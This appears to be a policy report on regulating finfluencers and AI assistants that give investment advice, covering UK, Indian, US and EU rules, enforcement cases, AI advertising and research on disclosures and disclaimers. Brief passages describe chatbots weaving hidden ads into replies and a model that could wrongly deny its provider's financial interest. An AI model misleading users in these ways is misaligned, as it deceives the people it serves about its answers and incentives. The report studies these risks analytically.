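Now suppose the finfluencer improvises a second video, which promises that Tarn Foods will double and carries the same link. The finfluencer has probably committed an offence, because nobody approved the video. The FCA may also treat Pellworth as having caused it, even though Pellworth neither wrote, saw nor controlled it, because the video contains Pellworth's referral link. A broker that pays by results therefore risks being held responsible for any promotion that contains its links. A firm that only approves a promotion is safer, because it isn't necessarily responsible if someone alters the promotion without permission.

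Having to answer for finfluencers gives brokers a reason to work with fewer of them. The FCA tells brokers to consider how many partnerships they can properly monitor. The poor practices it has seen include having many affiliates but few compliance staff, and leaving affiliates to work out the rules for themselves. Better firms let affiliates use only material that the firm has prepared, and drop those who keep breaking the rules.

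The FCA received 110 responses to its draft guidance, and several respondents argued that influencers and social media platforms should carry more responsibility. Pellworth can fairly complain about getting into trouble over someone it doesn't employ, but it chose the finfluencer and decided to pay per account, which makes exaggeration profitable.

### India's association ban

SEBI restricts these deals directly rather than relying on firms to supervise them. Since August 2024, Regulation 16A of the *Securities and Exchange Board of India (Intermediaries) Regulations, 2008* has barred regulated firms and their agents from any direct or indirect association with people who, without SEBI's permission, give advice or recommendations about securities or claim returns or performance. Association means a transaction involving money or money's worth, the referral of a client, an interaction of information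 technology systems, or anything similar.

SEBI's ban applies to the person, not just the post. In the UK, Pellworth could sponsor a careful video by someone who also posts wild share tips, though the FCA would expect it to think hard about that choice. An Indian broker can't pay the same finfluencer even for a video about budgeting. It must also ensure that the people it works with don't start giving unlicensed advice later. Penalties for a breach can go as far as cancelling the firm's registration.

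India's rules make an exception for people engaged in investor education, as long as they give no unlicensed advice and make no unlicensed claims about returns, directly or indirectly. Some exception of this kind was hard to avoid, because several regulators had themselves worked with finfluencers on investor awareness campaigns, as IOSCO found. But the Indian exception depends on everything the teacher does, so a broker that sponsors a course on reading company accounts loses its protection if the teacher recommends Tarn Foods shares in a Telegram group. SEBI's limit on discussing recent prices also makes it easy to slip from education into advice. A separate exception lets firms keep using platforms that satisfy SEBI they can prevent and remove unlicensed advice and claims.

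The ban was also supposed to make registration more attractive. Outlook Business' *SEBI Amends Rules to Regulate Finfluencers* quotes market experts as saying that it sets a standard of accountability by requiring finfluencers to register. Strictly, it makes registration a condition of working with brokers. But registration is unattractive to finfluencers who would need the adviser's licence, because they lose the commission whether or not they register, and the easiest income to keep is what followers pay them directly.

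### M1 Finance

In the United States, FINRA has no power over most finfluencers, so it can reach them only through the brokers that pay them. In March 2024 FINRA fined M1 Finance, an online broker, $850,000 in its first formal disciplinary action over a firm's supervision of social media influencers.

M1 Finance paid about 1,700 influencers between January 2020 and April 2023. Each had a unique link and earned an uncapped flat fee for every new account a customer opened and funded through it. M1 Finance supplied graphics and a "Welcome Guide" listing features worth mentioning. The influencers helped bring in more than 39,400 accounts, an average of about 23 each.

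Some of the posts were misleading. One influencer promoted M1 Finance's margin loans, which let customers borrow against their investments, by saying that customers could repay whenever they liked. But M1 Finance could raise the collateral it required at any time and sell a customer's shares without contacting them first. Other influencers claimed that the service was completely free without mentioning that fees might apply, according to freewritings.law's *Broker Dealer Settles FINRA Charges for Failures* (2024).

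M1 Finance had not approved the posts before use or kept copies, and it had no reasonable system for supervising them. It settled without admitting or denying the charges and agreed to certify that it had fixed the problems.

The case shows why regulators like this mechanism. FINRA dealt with 1,700 influencers in one action, without having to prove that any follower had lost money or that any influencer had meant to deceive. The penalty looks small, though, at about $22 per account. A broker that already pays a fee per account could treat that as a modest rise in marketing costs. FINRA announced no compensation for customers who had believed the posts.

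Within months of the first case, TradeZero, a trading platform for retail investors, agreed to pay $250,000 for much the same failures after an investigation of nearly two and a half years, according to Troutman's *FINRA's Crackdown on Firms' Use of Social Media Influencers Continues* (2024). The new supervisory systems probably cost these firms more than the fines did, and may have done more good.

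### The European rules that fell in November 2026

The EU's finfluencer rules were part of the Retail Investment Strategy, a package that the European Commission proposed in 2023 to get more households investing. In July 2025 negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed that finfluencers would have to sign a contract with the issuer of any financial product they promoted, according to Agence Europe's *Retail investment*. This would help regulators, who had told IOSCO that business relationships often leave no written record. Finfluencers would also have had to disclose their deals. The package would have tightened supervision of overseas firms that target EU investors online without the right licence, according to Linklaters' *EU Retail Investment Strategy*.

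Negotiators agreed on the whole package in December 2025. In June 2026, Mitra (2026) reported in *Member states split over EU retail strategy* that member states were divided over the package and that it had moved forward despite concerns that key conditions had not been met. Even without further trouble, most of the rules would not have applied until about the second quarter of 2029.

On 12 November 2026 the Parliament rejected the directive that contained the finfluencer rules by 300 votes to 286, though most people had expected the vote to be a formality. The finfluencer rules had little to do with the result. According to Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *EU-Parlament stimmt gegen neue Schutzregeln für Kleinanleger*, René Repasi, who leads the German Social Democrats in the Parliament, objected that the directive would overload consumers with information and that negotiators had left out a ban on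 commissions. The conservative Markus Ferber objected to more layers of regulation but wanted to keep the finfluencer rules. Mulder (2026), in *EU Friday*, blames the fund industry, which had lobbied against the directive. A separate regulation, on the information sheets that come with investment products, passed the same week.

The directive could still pass, since the member states have yet to vote and negotiators could amend the text. But Stéphanie Yon-Courtin, the Parliament's lead negotiator, says in Renew Europe's *Making investors out of Europeans* (2026) that the earlier vote delays the finfluencer rule indefinitely, and calls that a "gift to online scammers". That is a little overstated, because EU law already requires investment firms to keep their marketing fair, clear and not misleading, and scammers were never likely to sign contracts with issuers. The bigger loss is the written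 record of ordinary sponsorship deals.

### Where the money went instead

Holding authorised firms responsible for what finfluencers say on their behalf works on finfluencers who want those firms' money. Those who can earn elsewhere have two obvious alternatives, and there is limited evidence on how many took them.

The threat of losing FCA authorisation works on Pellworth, but not on an overseas broker that has no UK licence to lose. The FCA describes a similar problem within corporate groups. An authorised UK firm and an unregulated overseas firm in the same group share a social media account, and customers click a link wrongly believing that they are dealing with the UK firm. They may assume they have protection that they lack. The FCA expects firms to prevent this. It also warns that a notice saying a promotion isn't meant for UK consumers is unlikely to be enough unless the company also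 stops them from signing up.

The other alternative is selling courses. The FCA has noticed online discussion groups set up to steer people towards a particular course. In India, Avadhut Sathe's academy collected an average of around Rs 17,800 (roughly $200) from each participant, according to SEBI. The association ban doesn't apply to a business like that, because its money comes from students and it doesn't need a broker.

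Neither example proves that the rules caused a move. Companies were using offshore affiliates before 2024, and much of Sathe's income may have come before the ban. CFA Institute's two Indian reviews offer a rough check on whether the ban reduced tipping. Both found the same proportion of finfluencers giving explicit share tips, and all the posts in the second review date from after the ban. The sample is small, and the ban targeted sponsorship, which could have fallen without any change in tipping. Still, the reviews don't support the hope that finfluencers would stop giving tips once brokers stopped paying them.

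### Firms that run their own assistant

Holding authorised firms responsible for those who speak for them is easiest to apply to AI assistants when a firm offers one to its own customers. Pellworth's chatbot speaks for Pellworth, so regulators don't need to find a payment linking the two.

SEBI's Regulation 16C, in force since February 2025, makes any regulated firm that uses AI "solely responsible" for the output it relies on, for the security of investors' data and for compliance with the law. The rule applies at any scale of use, whether the firm built or bought the tool, and covers both assistants that investors talk to and tools that staff use internally. SEBI had already imposed a similar duty on advisers, and 16C extends it to brokers, fund managers and other regulated firms.

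A broker that builds a chatbot on OpenAI's model must therefore answer for the model's mistakes. The broker can't inspect the model, but it can test the chatbot, limit it to a few subjects or choose another supplier, and a customer can do none of these things. The broker can also negotiate a contract that makes the supplier share the cost. If the broker weren't responsible, the customer would have to work out which company caused the error before anyone accepted the complaint.

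American regulators reached the same position without a new rule. According to *AI Promises to Be a Wild Card for FinServ Industry* (Christie, 2024), the SEC has made clear that advisers remain responsible when they use AI tools for recommendations. FINRA reminded brokers in a June 2024 notice that its rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other tool. The FCA likewise applies its promotion rules to every channel, and its guidance makes firms responsible for every promotion they make or cause, with no exception for those written by software.

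A firm's supervisory duties are harder to extend to AI assistants than its responsibility for what they say. FINRA faulted M1 Finance for failing to keep influencers' posts and to approve them in advance. A firm can record everything its chatbot tells customers, but it can't approve each answer in advance because the chatbot writes it only after the customer asks.

FINRA's rules contain a partial way round this. A message that goes to more than 25 retail investors within 30 days generally needs a qualified supervisor's approval before use, while correspondence with fewer people needs supervision but not advance approval. An answer to one customer looks like correspondence, which spares the broker advance approval but fits the risk badly. If a flaw in the model leads a chatbot to tell 5,000 customers in slightly different words that they can repay a margin loan whenever they like, the broker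 has done what M1 Finance's influencer did, on a larger scale. Testing the whole system therefore has to replace approving each message, as it did for robo-advisers. The broker would put hundreds of versions of the margin question to the chatbot before launch and after each update, and read a sample of the real conversations.

### Firms that pay to appear in somebody else's assistant

If Pellworth buys a labelled advertisement in ChatGPT, section 21 applies to it much as it would to an advertisement anywhere else. The wording is fixed, Pellworth can approve it and keep a copy, and the FCA can ask to see it.

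Suppose an authorised firm pays an AI provider for each user who opens an account through a link in the assistant's answers. The FCA calls this kind of arrangement affiliate marketing, and the AI provider is in the position of the finfluencer. The FCA may then treat the firm as having caused any promotion that includes its link, whoever wrote it.

M1 Finance could have read its influencers' posts, but Pellworth couldn't see the assistant's answers unless the provider shared them, and users would have a good privacy argument against that. M1 Finance had 1,700 partners who each posted a manageable amount, while Pellworth would have one partner producing perhaps millions of answers, so the FCA's advice to limit the number of partnerships wouldn't help. Its advice to drop affiliates who keep breaking the rules would be hard to follow, because a broker can replace a finfluencer much more easily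 than it can replace ChatGPT.

The FCA's list of good practices suggests one solution: letting affiliates use only content that the firm has prepared. The assistant could show a fixed panel about Pellworth, in wording Pellworth has approved, visibly separate from the generated answer. But the user reads both, and a balanced panel does little good beneath a paragraph explaining why Pellworth is perfect for a nervous beginner. Pellworth would also need a contract that forbids the assistant from praising it in the generated text, and test results showing that the provider complies. Small brokers may not have the bargaining power to get either.

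A deal like this might be illegal in India. An AI provider whose assistant recommends particular shares arguably "provides advice or any recommendation" about securities without SEBI's permission. A broker that pays the provider commission, or connects customers' accounts to the assistant, would then have an association with the provider. A broker's app running inside ChatGPT fits the phrase "interaction of information technology systems" fairly well. Regulation 16A applies even to unpaid advice, so the provider's best argument under India's adviser rules wouldn't help. The exception for education wouldn't either, unless the assistant gave no tips to anyone.

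Taken literally, SEBI's ban would also stop a broker from buying ChatGPT subscriptions for its staff, since that is a transaction involving money. SEBI can't have meant this, because Regulation 16C, which it added six months later, assumes that firms buy AI from outside suppliers. The sensible reading is that a firm may buy the tool and take responsibility for it, but may not pay for referrals from an assistant that gives unlicensed tips. SEBI could also approve an AI provider as a digital platform if the provider showed that it prevents such tips. Either way, a rule India wrote for finfluencers may already address referral commissions in AI assistants.

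### When nobody has paid

Nobody paid for the assistant's advice to the 34-year-old to buy Tarn Foods, so India's ban on regulated firms associating with unregistered advisers does not apply, and FINRA has no member firm to fine.

In the UK, the reply might also be an illegal promotion by the AI provider, because section 21 applies to anyone who communicates a promotion.

| Question under section 21 | Sponsored video with Pellworth's link | Assistant's unpaid reply |
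|---|---|---|
| Who communicates it or causes it? | The finfluencer and Pellworth | The AI provider, probably |
| Does it invite or induce someone to invest? | Yes | Arguable |
| Is it in the course of business? | Yes, because of the commission | Probably |
| Can it have an effect in the UK? | Yes | Yes |
| Has an authorised firm made or approved it? | Only if Pellworth approves it | No |
| Does an exemption apply? | None obvious | Probably, for one-off communications |

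The business test is the provider's strongest defence under Article 53, but the business test in section 21 is much looser. The FCA thinks section 21 requires only a commercial interest, which can be indirect, and means to capture "any level of commerciality". In one of its examples, an influencer promotes a firm for free to attract views that the platform pays for. In another, the influencer only wants more followers in order to charge brands more later. Both are probably acting in the course of business. An AI provider that sells subscriptions and advertising, and gives share tips among its other services, looks very similar.

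The provider has a better argument about inducement. Under the FCA's perimeter guidance, an inducement is something promotional that aims, on its face, to lead a person to invest. The influencers in the FCA's examples all want the audience to choose a particular firm. The provider has no stake in whether the user buys Tarn Foods, and the same assistant might have told another person to pay off a credit card first. But the user sees only the words, and "start with £5,000" is a fairly direct push. A reply that set out Tarn Foods' profits and risks without a recommendation would be much safer.

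Even if the reply is an inducement, it probably falls within an exemption. The Treasury's order exempts one-off communications, and a communication counts as one-off if it goes to a single recipient, names a product chosen with that person's circumstances in mind, and isn't part of an organised marketing campaign. The reply to the 34-year-old seems to meet all three conditions. The exemption makes sense for a letter from a solicitor or an accountant, but it works oddly for an AI assistant, because tailoring the tip to the user makes it look like regulated advice while also taking it out of the promotion rules. If the provider then falls outside the advice rules because advising isn't its business, neither regime covers the reply. A vaguer answer, such as a list of three shares to buy this month, is less likely to qualify for the exemption, although it is also less likely to persuade anyone.

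A court might disagree on any of these points, and the FCA wrote its 2024 guidance about influencers. But even if the regulator won, it would gain little. An unauthorised provider can make a promotion lawfully only if an authorised firm approves the content, and no firm could approve answers that the assistant hasn't written yet. The provider would have to block the question, which is the same bad outcome that prosecuting it for unlicensed advice would produce.

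Authorised firms still have some duties when an assistant mentions them for free. If Pellworth reposts a screenshot in which ChatGPT calls it the best broker for beginners, Pellworth is responsible for the claim, just as it would be if it shared a customer's post. Its own web pages are promotions too, and assistants read them. The FCA expects firms to write promotions that still make sense when a third party passes them on to people outside the intended audience. An assistant's summary can leave out risks that a forwarded link would keep, so a prudent firm would put the risks next to the benefits, where a summary is less likely to omit them.

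A harder case is a firm that pays a marketing agency to get AI assistants to mention its products. The firm has in a sense paid for the recommendation, but the AI provider has received nothing and may not know about the arrangement. The firm might be causing a promotion to be made, or it might only be running a good website. The FCA could settle this with an example in its guidance, preferably before the practice becomes common.

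Authorised firms can be held responsible for their own AI assistants in the same way as for finfluencers, except that a firm has to test the system because it can't approve each answer. For paid referrals, the approach has to change because the firm needs access to test results and some control over what the assistant says around its link, and only the AI provider can give it these. The approach doesn't work for unpaid recommendations, because there is no authorised firm to hold responsible, and section 21 is a poor substitute.

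## Disclosure and disclaimers

Regulators can't check every tip, so they often settle for making sure the audience knows something about the person giving it. A disclosure reveals an interest, such as the £50 a broker pays a finfluencer for each new account, which gives viewers a reason to trust the tip more or less. A disclaimer, such as "this is not financial advice", denies responsibility and mostly protects whoever wrote it. People often put both in the same caption, as Kim Kardashian did in a well-known case on paid investment posts.

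### What people must reveal

On 13 June 2021 Kardashian posted a story to her roughly 225 million Instagram followers about EthereumMax, a crypto token launched the previous month. She wrote that the story was not financial advice, and that friends had just told her the token's backers had destroyed a large part of their own holding. The story linked to a site that explained how to buy the token, and its hashtags included "#ad". The SEC found that the story broke the law despite the disclaimer and this rough disclosure.

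The law was section 17(b) of the Securities Act of 1933, which Congress wrote with paid-for tip sheets and newspaper articles in mind. Anyone who publicises a security in return for something of value from its issuer, an underwriter or a dealer must fully disclose both the payment and the amount. EthereumMax had paid Kardashian $250,000, but "#ad" showed only that the post was paid for, not who had paid or how much. In October 2022 she settled for $1.26 million, consisting of a $1 million penalty and the fee with interest, without admitting or denying the findings. She also agreed not to promote crypto securities for three years.

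Section 17(b) is much easier to use than a fraud charge because the SEC did not have to prove that the post was false or that anyone lost money, but it covers less conduct. A finfluencer who takes Pellworth's money and praises Tarn Foods shares must state the fee, since a broker counts as a dealer under the act. The section doesn't cover a video that only urges people to open a Pellworth account, because the video doesn't describe a security. It also doesn't require finfluencers to mention Tarn Foods shares they own if they have received nothing from anyone.

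Article 20 of the EU's Market Abuse Regulation requires anyone who produces or spreads investment recommendations to take reasonable care to present them objectively, and to disclose their interests and conflicts of interest in the investment. Someone who tells followers to buy a company's shares must therefore disclose owning them, even if nobody paid for the video. More detailed rules require people who make recommendations to give their name and keep facts separate from opinions. People who repeatedly recommend investments and appear to have financial expertise, as many finfluencers do, have further duties, such as explaining how they arrived at a valuation. Member states must set the maximum fine for an individual at €500,000 or more.

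In June 2023, France passed a law covering influencers in any field who promote something for money or benefits in kind. They must label such posts as advertising or a commercial collaboration for as long as the promotion lasts, and a 2024 revision allows equivalent wording. Influencers who hide the commercial purpose risk up to two years in prison and a fine of €300,000. Lawmakers evidently didn't think a label was enough for the riskiest products, because they banned influencers from promoting certain speculative contracts and allowed them to promote crypto services only if the company behind the service is registered or approved.

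SEBI's newest rule covers speakers' identity rather than their earnings. SEBI's *Ease of Doing Investment (EoDI)* (2026), a circular issued on 26 February, requires registered firms and their agents to show their registered name and number on their social media profiles and at the start of every video or post about securities. The rule has applied to new content since 1 May 2026, both in public and in closed WhatsApp and Telegram groups. A company with several registrations must open each video with the registration that covers it. Fund distributors must give the fund company's name and number before their own.

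The circular binds only people whom SEBI already regulates, so it places no new duty on unregistered finfluencers. SEBI wants to help investors tell regulated content from the rest, but this works only if viewers notice when a registration number is missing and check the numbers they do see, because a fraudster can copy a real one.

### How many comply

For *The Finfluencer Appeal* (2024), CFA Institute reviewed finfluencer posts available in the US and several European countries. Only 20% of the content that recommended an investment carried any disclosure. Some finfluencers may have had nothing to disclose, but when the European Commission checked 576 influencers of all kinds in 2024, it found that nearly all of them posted commercial content and only one in five labelled it consistently.

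India's figures look better. CFA Institute found that 30 of its 48 Indian finfluencers (62.5%) disclosed sponsorships or other conflicts of interest, whereas 63% failed to do so adequately in its previous review. That is a big improvement if the two reviews applied the same standard. The newer review counts people, not posts, so it can't show how many sponsored videos went unlabelled. Its summary describes the other 18 people as failing to disclose, but according to its detailed findings, some may have had no deals in the period. The reviewers also found finfluencers who disclosed a paid partnership without naming the brand, so viewers couldn't tell which part of the video was sponsored.

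### Whether disclosure changes decisions

Even perfect compliance would help only if people made better decisions after reading a disclosure, and several experiments suggest that they often don't.

In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) asked students to guess the value of a jar of coins that they saw briefly from a distance. Each student got a suggestion from an adviser who had examined the jar closely. Some advisers earned more when the student's guess was accurate, while others earned more when it was high. On average, advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $16. Those paid for high guesses suggested about $20 when their incentive was hidden from the students and about $24 when it was disclosed.

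The students discounted the disclosed advice, but not enough to make up for the extra exaggeration. They guessed about $18 when the adviser's incentive was disclosed, about $17 when it was hidden, and $14 when the adviser had none. The researchers suggest that advisers exaggerated partly to offset the discount they expected and partly because a warning made them feel freer to mislead.

Disclosure can also confuse people about price. In 2004, James Lacko and Janis Pappalardo of the US Federal Trade Commission published an experiment in which more than 500 recent mortgage customers compared loan offers. People were more likely to choose the more expensive loan when the paperwork showed the broker's commission. The commission made the broker's offer look expensive even when it cost less overall.

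Disclosure sometimes raises trust in a biased adviser. *Conflict of Interest Disclosure as an Expertise Cue* (Sah, Malaviya and Thompson, 2018) studied blog posts whose writers disclosed a sponsor. Readers who processed the disclosure quickly tended to trust the blogger more, apparently because they took sponsorship as a sign of expertise. Readers who thought about it carefully trusted the blogger less. This is the experiment closest to social media, and it suggests that labels on short videos may raise trust in sponsored creators, because few viewers stop to think about them.

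People may also follow advice they distrust. In *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that disclosure could lower trust and still make people more likely to follow the advice, because refusing would have looked like an accusation. The pressure eased when someone else made the disclosure, when people could decide in private, and when they could change their minds later.

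The best evidence for disclosure is its effect on advisers. In *Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014), advisers who could choose whether to accept a conflict of interest were more likely to turn it down if they would have to disclose it. A finfluencer who lives on commission can't easily do that. None of these experiments involved finfluencers or people's own savings, so they show how disclosure can go wrong more than how often it does. Disclosures also help journalists and regulators, who can see from a sponsor's name whom to ask about the deal.

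### Advertising in AI assistants

An AI assistant that carries no advertising and earns no commission has almost nothing to disclose. One exception is advice about its provider's own shares. Google, for example, has an interest in whether Gemini recommends buying shares in its parent company, Alphabet. Advertising gives providers an interest in many more answers, and most large providers now sell it.

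OpenAI began testing ads in the US in February 2026, added eight more markets over six months, and then announced an expansion to 31 European countries, according to its *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026). In that announcement, OpenAI repeats its promise to label ads and keep answers independent of them.

OpenAI lets approved US advertisers promote brokerages, financial planning, mortgages, personal loans and credit cards, and may ask them for proof of a licence. It refuses ads for debt settlement, credit repair and bullion, and blocks financial services ads outside the US unless it has approved them. Advertisers can't guarantee returns or imitate ChatGPT's appearance or voice. A company that passes users on to another provider must disclose this before it collects their personal details. A US equivalent of Pellworth could therefore buy a labelled ad that appears with an answer about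 shares.

How often that happens is unclear. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* reports that the research firm SE Ranking tried 50,006 commercial prompts in the US in July 2026 and got an ad on 26% of them. SE Ranking sells ad-tracking software, and because it chose commercial prompts, we can infer little from its figure about questions on pensions. According to Marketing Brew's *ChatGPT is making room for ads from regulated verticals*, an OpenAI spokesperson said that ChatGPT shows ads in financial conversations only in limited circumstances.

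Search Engine Journal reported that in August, four months after OpenAI relaxed its rule on financial advice, the company's launch announcement still included a promise of no ads near "sensitive or regulated topics". Someone who relied on the announcement would have been wrong about when to expect an ad.

Google sells ads in AI Mode, the conversational version of its search engine. In October it announced that it was extending them to ten more countries, including India, Australia and Canada, and promised clear labels (Sood, 2026, *Google AI Mode is getting more ads*). In the US, sponsored results can now also appear when a user asks a follow-up question. In May, Google described a shopping format whose offers would "naturally surface in the AI Mode response". An ad is harder to separate from an answer when it appears inside the answer. Google is now preparing to put ads in the Gemini app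 too, and may target them using what people reveal in conversation (Fraga, 2026, *Google prepara anúncios no Gemini e pode usar conversas para segmentar publicidade*).

Microsoft put ads in Copilot before OpenAI put them in ChatGPT, as Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT* (2026) notes. Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think* pledges to keep ads out of Claude, including sponsored links beside conversations. Anthropic then ran a Super Bowl campaign on the slogan "Ads are coming to AI. But not to Claude." This is a real-life example of the behavior described in *Nothing to Declare*, in which a company avoids a conflict of interest and uses its absence as a selling point. The incentive to do this lasts only as long as customers care, and Anthropic could change its mind.

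### What a label can and can't cover

Providers promise to label ads, but not the answers beside them. OpenAI lets users share an ad with ChatGPT and ask questions about it, and ChatGPT's answer is unlabelled even though the seller paid to reach the user. If advertisers have no influence over answers, as OpenAI states, this is harmless and may even help by giving the user a second opinion. But outsiders can't check whether advertisers influence answers, and a label can't show it either way.

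Advertising hidden inside an answer would be much harder to spot. For *GenAI Advertising* (2024), Tang, Sun and colleagues built a chatbot that worked personalised product ads into its replies and tested it on 179 people. Participants struggled to notice the ads and preferred the replies that contained them. They could click on an advertising disclosure, but when they wanted to change their ad settings, they tended to type the request into the chat instead.

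That result suggests a better form of disclosure than a small grey label. If Pellworth paid for each account opened through an assistant, the assistant could mention the £50 in the sentence that names Pellworth and explain the arrangement to anyone who asked. A finfluencer can't answer every follower's questions about a sponsor. But the provider would have to give the model information about the deal. A model that runs separately from the ad system may not have information about which ads appear beside its answers, so it could wrongly deny that its provider has a financial interest.

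Users of an assistant should also feel less of the pressure that Sah and colleagues found, because they decide in private and have no human adviser to offend by saying no. The experiment with the blog posts is less reassuring, because a brief "Sponsored" tag could make a broker look vetted, especially to people who already think the assistant's financial information is regulated.

The disclosure rules for finfluencers would apply to assistants rather patchily.

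| Rule | Answer that earns commission | Unpaid recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Section 17(b) (US) | Applies if an issuer or dealer pays and the answer describes a security; the provider must state the amount | Does not apply |
| Article 20 (EU) | Uncertain, because its definition of an investment recommendation covers information meant for the public | Uncertain for the same reason; if it applies, the provider must disclose its own interests |
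| French influencer law | Doubtful, because it covers those who trade on their fame with an audience | Does not apply |
| SEBI's 2026 circular | Covers social media posts by registered firms and their agents, so does not apply | Does not apply |

Ordinary consumer law fits assistants better. EU law requires traders who show search results to clearly disclose any paid ads or payments for a higher ranking. A provider that ranked Pellworth first because Pellworth had paid would probably break that rule if it didn't disclose the payment, whether or not the answer counted as financial advice. Unlike section 17(b), the rule doesn't require anyone to disclose the amount.

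Some commercial interests don't involve payment for a particular answer. Mills lists technical integrations and subscription tiers among the arrangements that may shape what users see. An assistant might mention a broker more often just because the broker's app already runs inside it and it can use the app. A short, honest label for that is hard to write, since nobody may have decided to favour the broker.

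In July 2023 the SEC proposed a rule for brokers and registered advisers that didn't depend on disclosure. Firms would have had to look for conflicts of interest in any technology they used to predict or guide investors' behaviour, and to eliminate any conflict that put the firm's interests ahead of investors', or neutralise its effect. The SEC doubted that disclosure would work when software interacts with huge numbers of investors, learns their preferences and changes quickly. Two of the five commissioners voted against the proposal. Critics objected that its definition of the technology was broad enough to include spreadsheets, and that it abandoned a long tradition of letting informed investors decide for themselves. The SEC withdrew it in June 2025.

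The rule would not have covered an AI provider without a licence, but its central idea suits assistants well because a provider can test for a conflict of interest directly. The provider could ask the assistant the same thousand questions twice, once with Pellworth as a paying partner and once without, and compare how often it mentions Pellworth. A regulator that saw the results would learn more than any user could from a label. Finfluencers can't run such a test to show what they would have recommended without the sponsor.

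### Disclaimers

In an FCA speech on 19 October 2026, reported by Grice (2026) in *FCA sounds the alarm on rise of unregulated AI financial advice*, Jessica Rusu called on AI providers to use "clear, proportionate and consistent disclaimers" to help consumers understand the limits of AI-generated financial information and advice, though the request carries no penalty.

A disclaimer on an AI assistant can correct users' beliefs about how reliable the AI is or about how well they are protected, and the FCA's own surveys suggest that only the second kind of belief needs much correcting. Most of the young investors already knew that AI can get things wrong, and only 23% of the AI users surveyed for Mills trusted it to avoid misleading information. But many people in both surveys were wrong about how well they were protected.

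Current disclaimers mostly cover what people already know. ChatGPT has long displayed a notice that it can make mistakes, but the notice doesn't mention that the ombudsman won't take a British user's complaint. The FCA gives that warning in its tips for using AI, telling investors that there is "no safety net". Showing a similar warning when an assistant recommends a particular investment would probably do more good than another reminder to check important information.

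The best count of how often AI models give disclaimers comes from medicine. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, put medical questions and images to successive models from several companies. The share of answers to questions that included a disclaimer, such as a reminder that the model is not a doctor, fell from 26% in 2022 to under 1% in 2025. Models that read the images more accurately tended to give fewer disclaimers. Disclaimers in financial answers may not have declined in the same way, but the study shows that disclaimers can become less common between versions without any announcement. A regulator that wants models to give them consistently therefore has to keep measuring how often they appear.

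More disclaimers won't help unless people act on them, and the wording seems to matter a lot. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered medical questions with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers expressed doubt in the first person, as in the paper's title, people agreed with it less often and got more questions right. Impersonal wording such as "it's not clear" had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant.

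Blanket disclaimers do less than the doubts about a particular answer that the experiment tested. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) gave 400 people AI advice on logic puzzles and estimation tasks, and tried several ways to discourage blind trust, including a disclaimer. The measures reduced overreliance but mostly failed to make people better at telling good advice from bad, and some people also ignored good advice. Someone deciding whether to move savings out of a current account could lose money that way too.

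#### Why a repeated warning loses force

People pay less attention to a warning after seeing it many times. Vance, Jenkins, Anderson and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, scanned people's brains and tracked their eyes while they looked at computer security warnings over five days, then followed others for three weeks as they installed apps on their phones. Attention and compliance both fell as people saw the same warning repeatedly, but they fell less when the warning's appearance varied.

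A warning on every answer also doesn't help users tell which answers to doubt. Suppose an assistant answers 100 questions about investments and gets 20 wrong. If it warns on all 100, 20% of the warned answers are wrong. If it warns on only 30, including 15 of the wrong ones, half of the warned answers are wrong, compared with about 7% of the others, so users would have a reason to check those 30.

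To do this, the provider needs some idea of which answers are risky. The type of question is a decent guide, so the provider doesn't need to predict individual errors. In Saturn's test, models did much worse on complex questions than on simple ones. A provider could put warnings on answers about pension withdrawals, tax allowances and recommendations of particular shares, and leave them off explanations of what a bond is. That is a reasonable reading of "proportionate", although the FCA hasn't defined the word.

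Consistency is trickier, because if every provider used the same disclaimer in the same place, users would learn what it means but would also stop noticing it sooner. Providers could instead agree on which facts a disclaimer must contain and which kinds of answer trigger it, while varying the wording and layout. An assistant can also fit the warning to the question, for example by telling someone who asks about moving a pension that a mistake may be irreversible and that no scheme would compensate them.

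The investment industry is already reconsidering its own risk warnings in a review led by the Investment Association, the trade body for fund managers. To support the review, the FCA published a page in December 2025 covering what it expects of firms that promote investments and common misconceptions about risk warnings, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA publishes new webpage on risk warnings for mainstream investments* (2025). Authorised firms must also follow the Consumer Duty, which among other things requires them to support customers' understanding. A warning that nobody takes in would not meet that standard. AI providers outside the perimeter have no such duty, so the FCA is asking them only for the warning.

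The FCA could still hold providers accountable for whether their disclaimers work. It has already measured how many people wrongly expect protection, and it could repeat the survey every year and publish separate results for each assistant's users. If just as many people were still mistaken a year after providers added disclaimers, the FCA would know that the disclaimers had failed and would have a much stronger case for asking Parliament for firmer measures.

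Disclosure applies to AI assistants only where a payment or another interest exists, and it needs adapting. The provider should state the payment in the answer it affects. Because users handle such information badly on their own, regulators should also see tests of whether the payment changes what the assistant recommends. Disclosure does nothing about bad advice that nobody paid for, which is still the more common problem with assistants. Disclaimers are easier to carry over, since a provider can add one to millions of conversations overnight, but they are worth having mainly to correct users' false belief that someone will compensate them if the advice goes wrong. They don't improve the advice, and a provider that has added one may feel that it has done enough.

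## Duties and liability of platforms

A fraudster will ignore a duty to disclose a payment. The regulator may never learn who the fraudster is, but it knows which platform carried the post. The FCA issued 2,329 warnings in 2025 about unauthorised or possibly fraudulent firms and people (FCA, 2026), while most of the finfluencer content that British investors see appears on platforms run by a few companies. Those companies hold the account details, choose which posts to recommend and, when the post is an advertisement, charge the poster.

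The law mostly protects platforms from liability for what their users post. A platform liable for every false post would need to check billions of posts before publication, or delete anything doubtful, including fair criticism of a company's shares. In India, the UK and the EU, a platform therefore keeps its protection until it learns of an illegal post and fails to act. In the United States, it stays protected even if it knows about the post and leaves it up.

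Most of the new rules start with paid advertisements, where this reasoning is weakest because the platform can check the advertiser's identity before an ad appears.

### India's checks and removal requests

In March 2025 SEBI announced that registered firms advertising on Google and Meta would have to sign up with the email address and mobile number that SEBI holds for them. The platform verifies the firm before its advertisements run. Meta added its own steps in July 2025, according to Aarna Law's *SEBI’s New Digital Compliance Rules* (2026). It asks for the SEBI registration number, sends a code to the registered contact, and shows the advertiser's name, number and location with the advertisement. Meta keeps those details in a public library for up to seven years. Foreign advertisers who target Indian investors go through the same checks.

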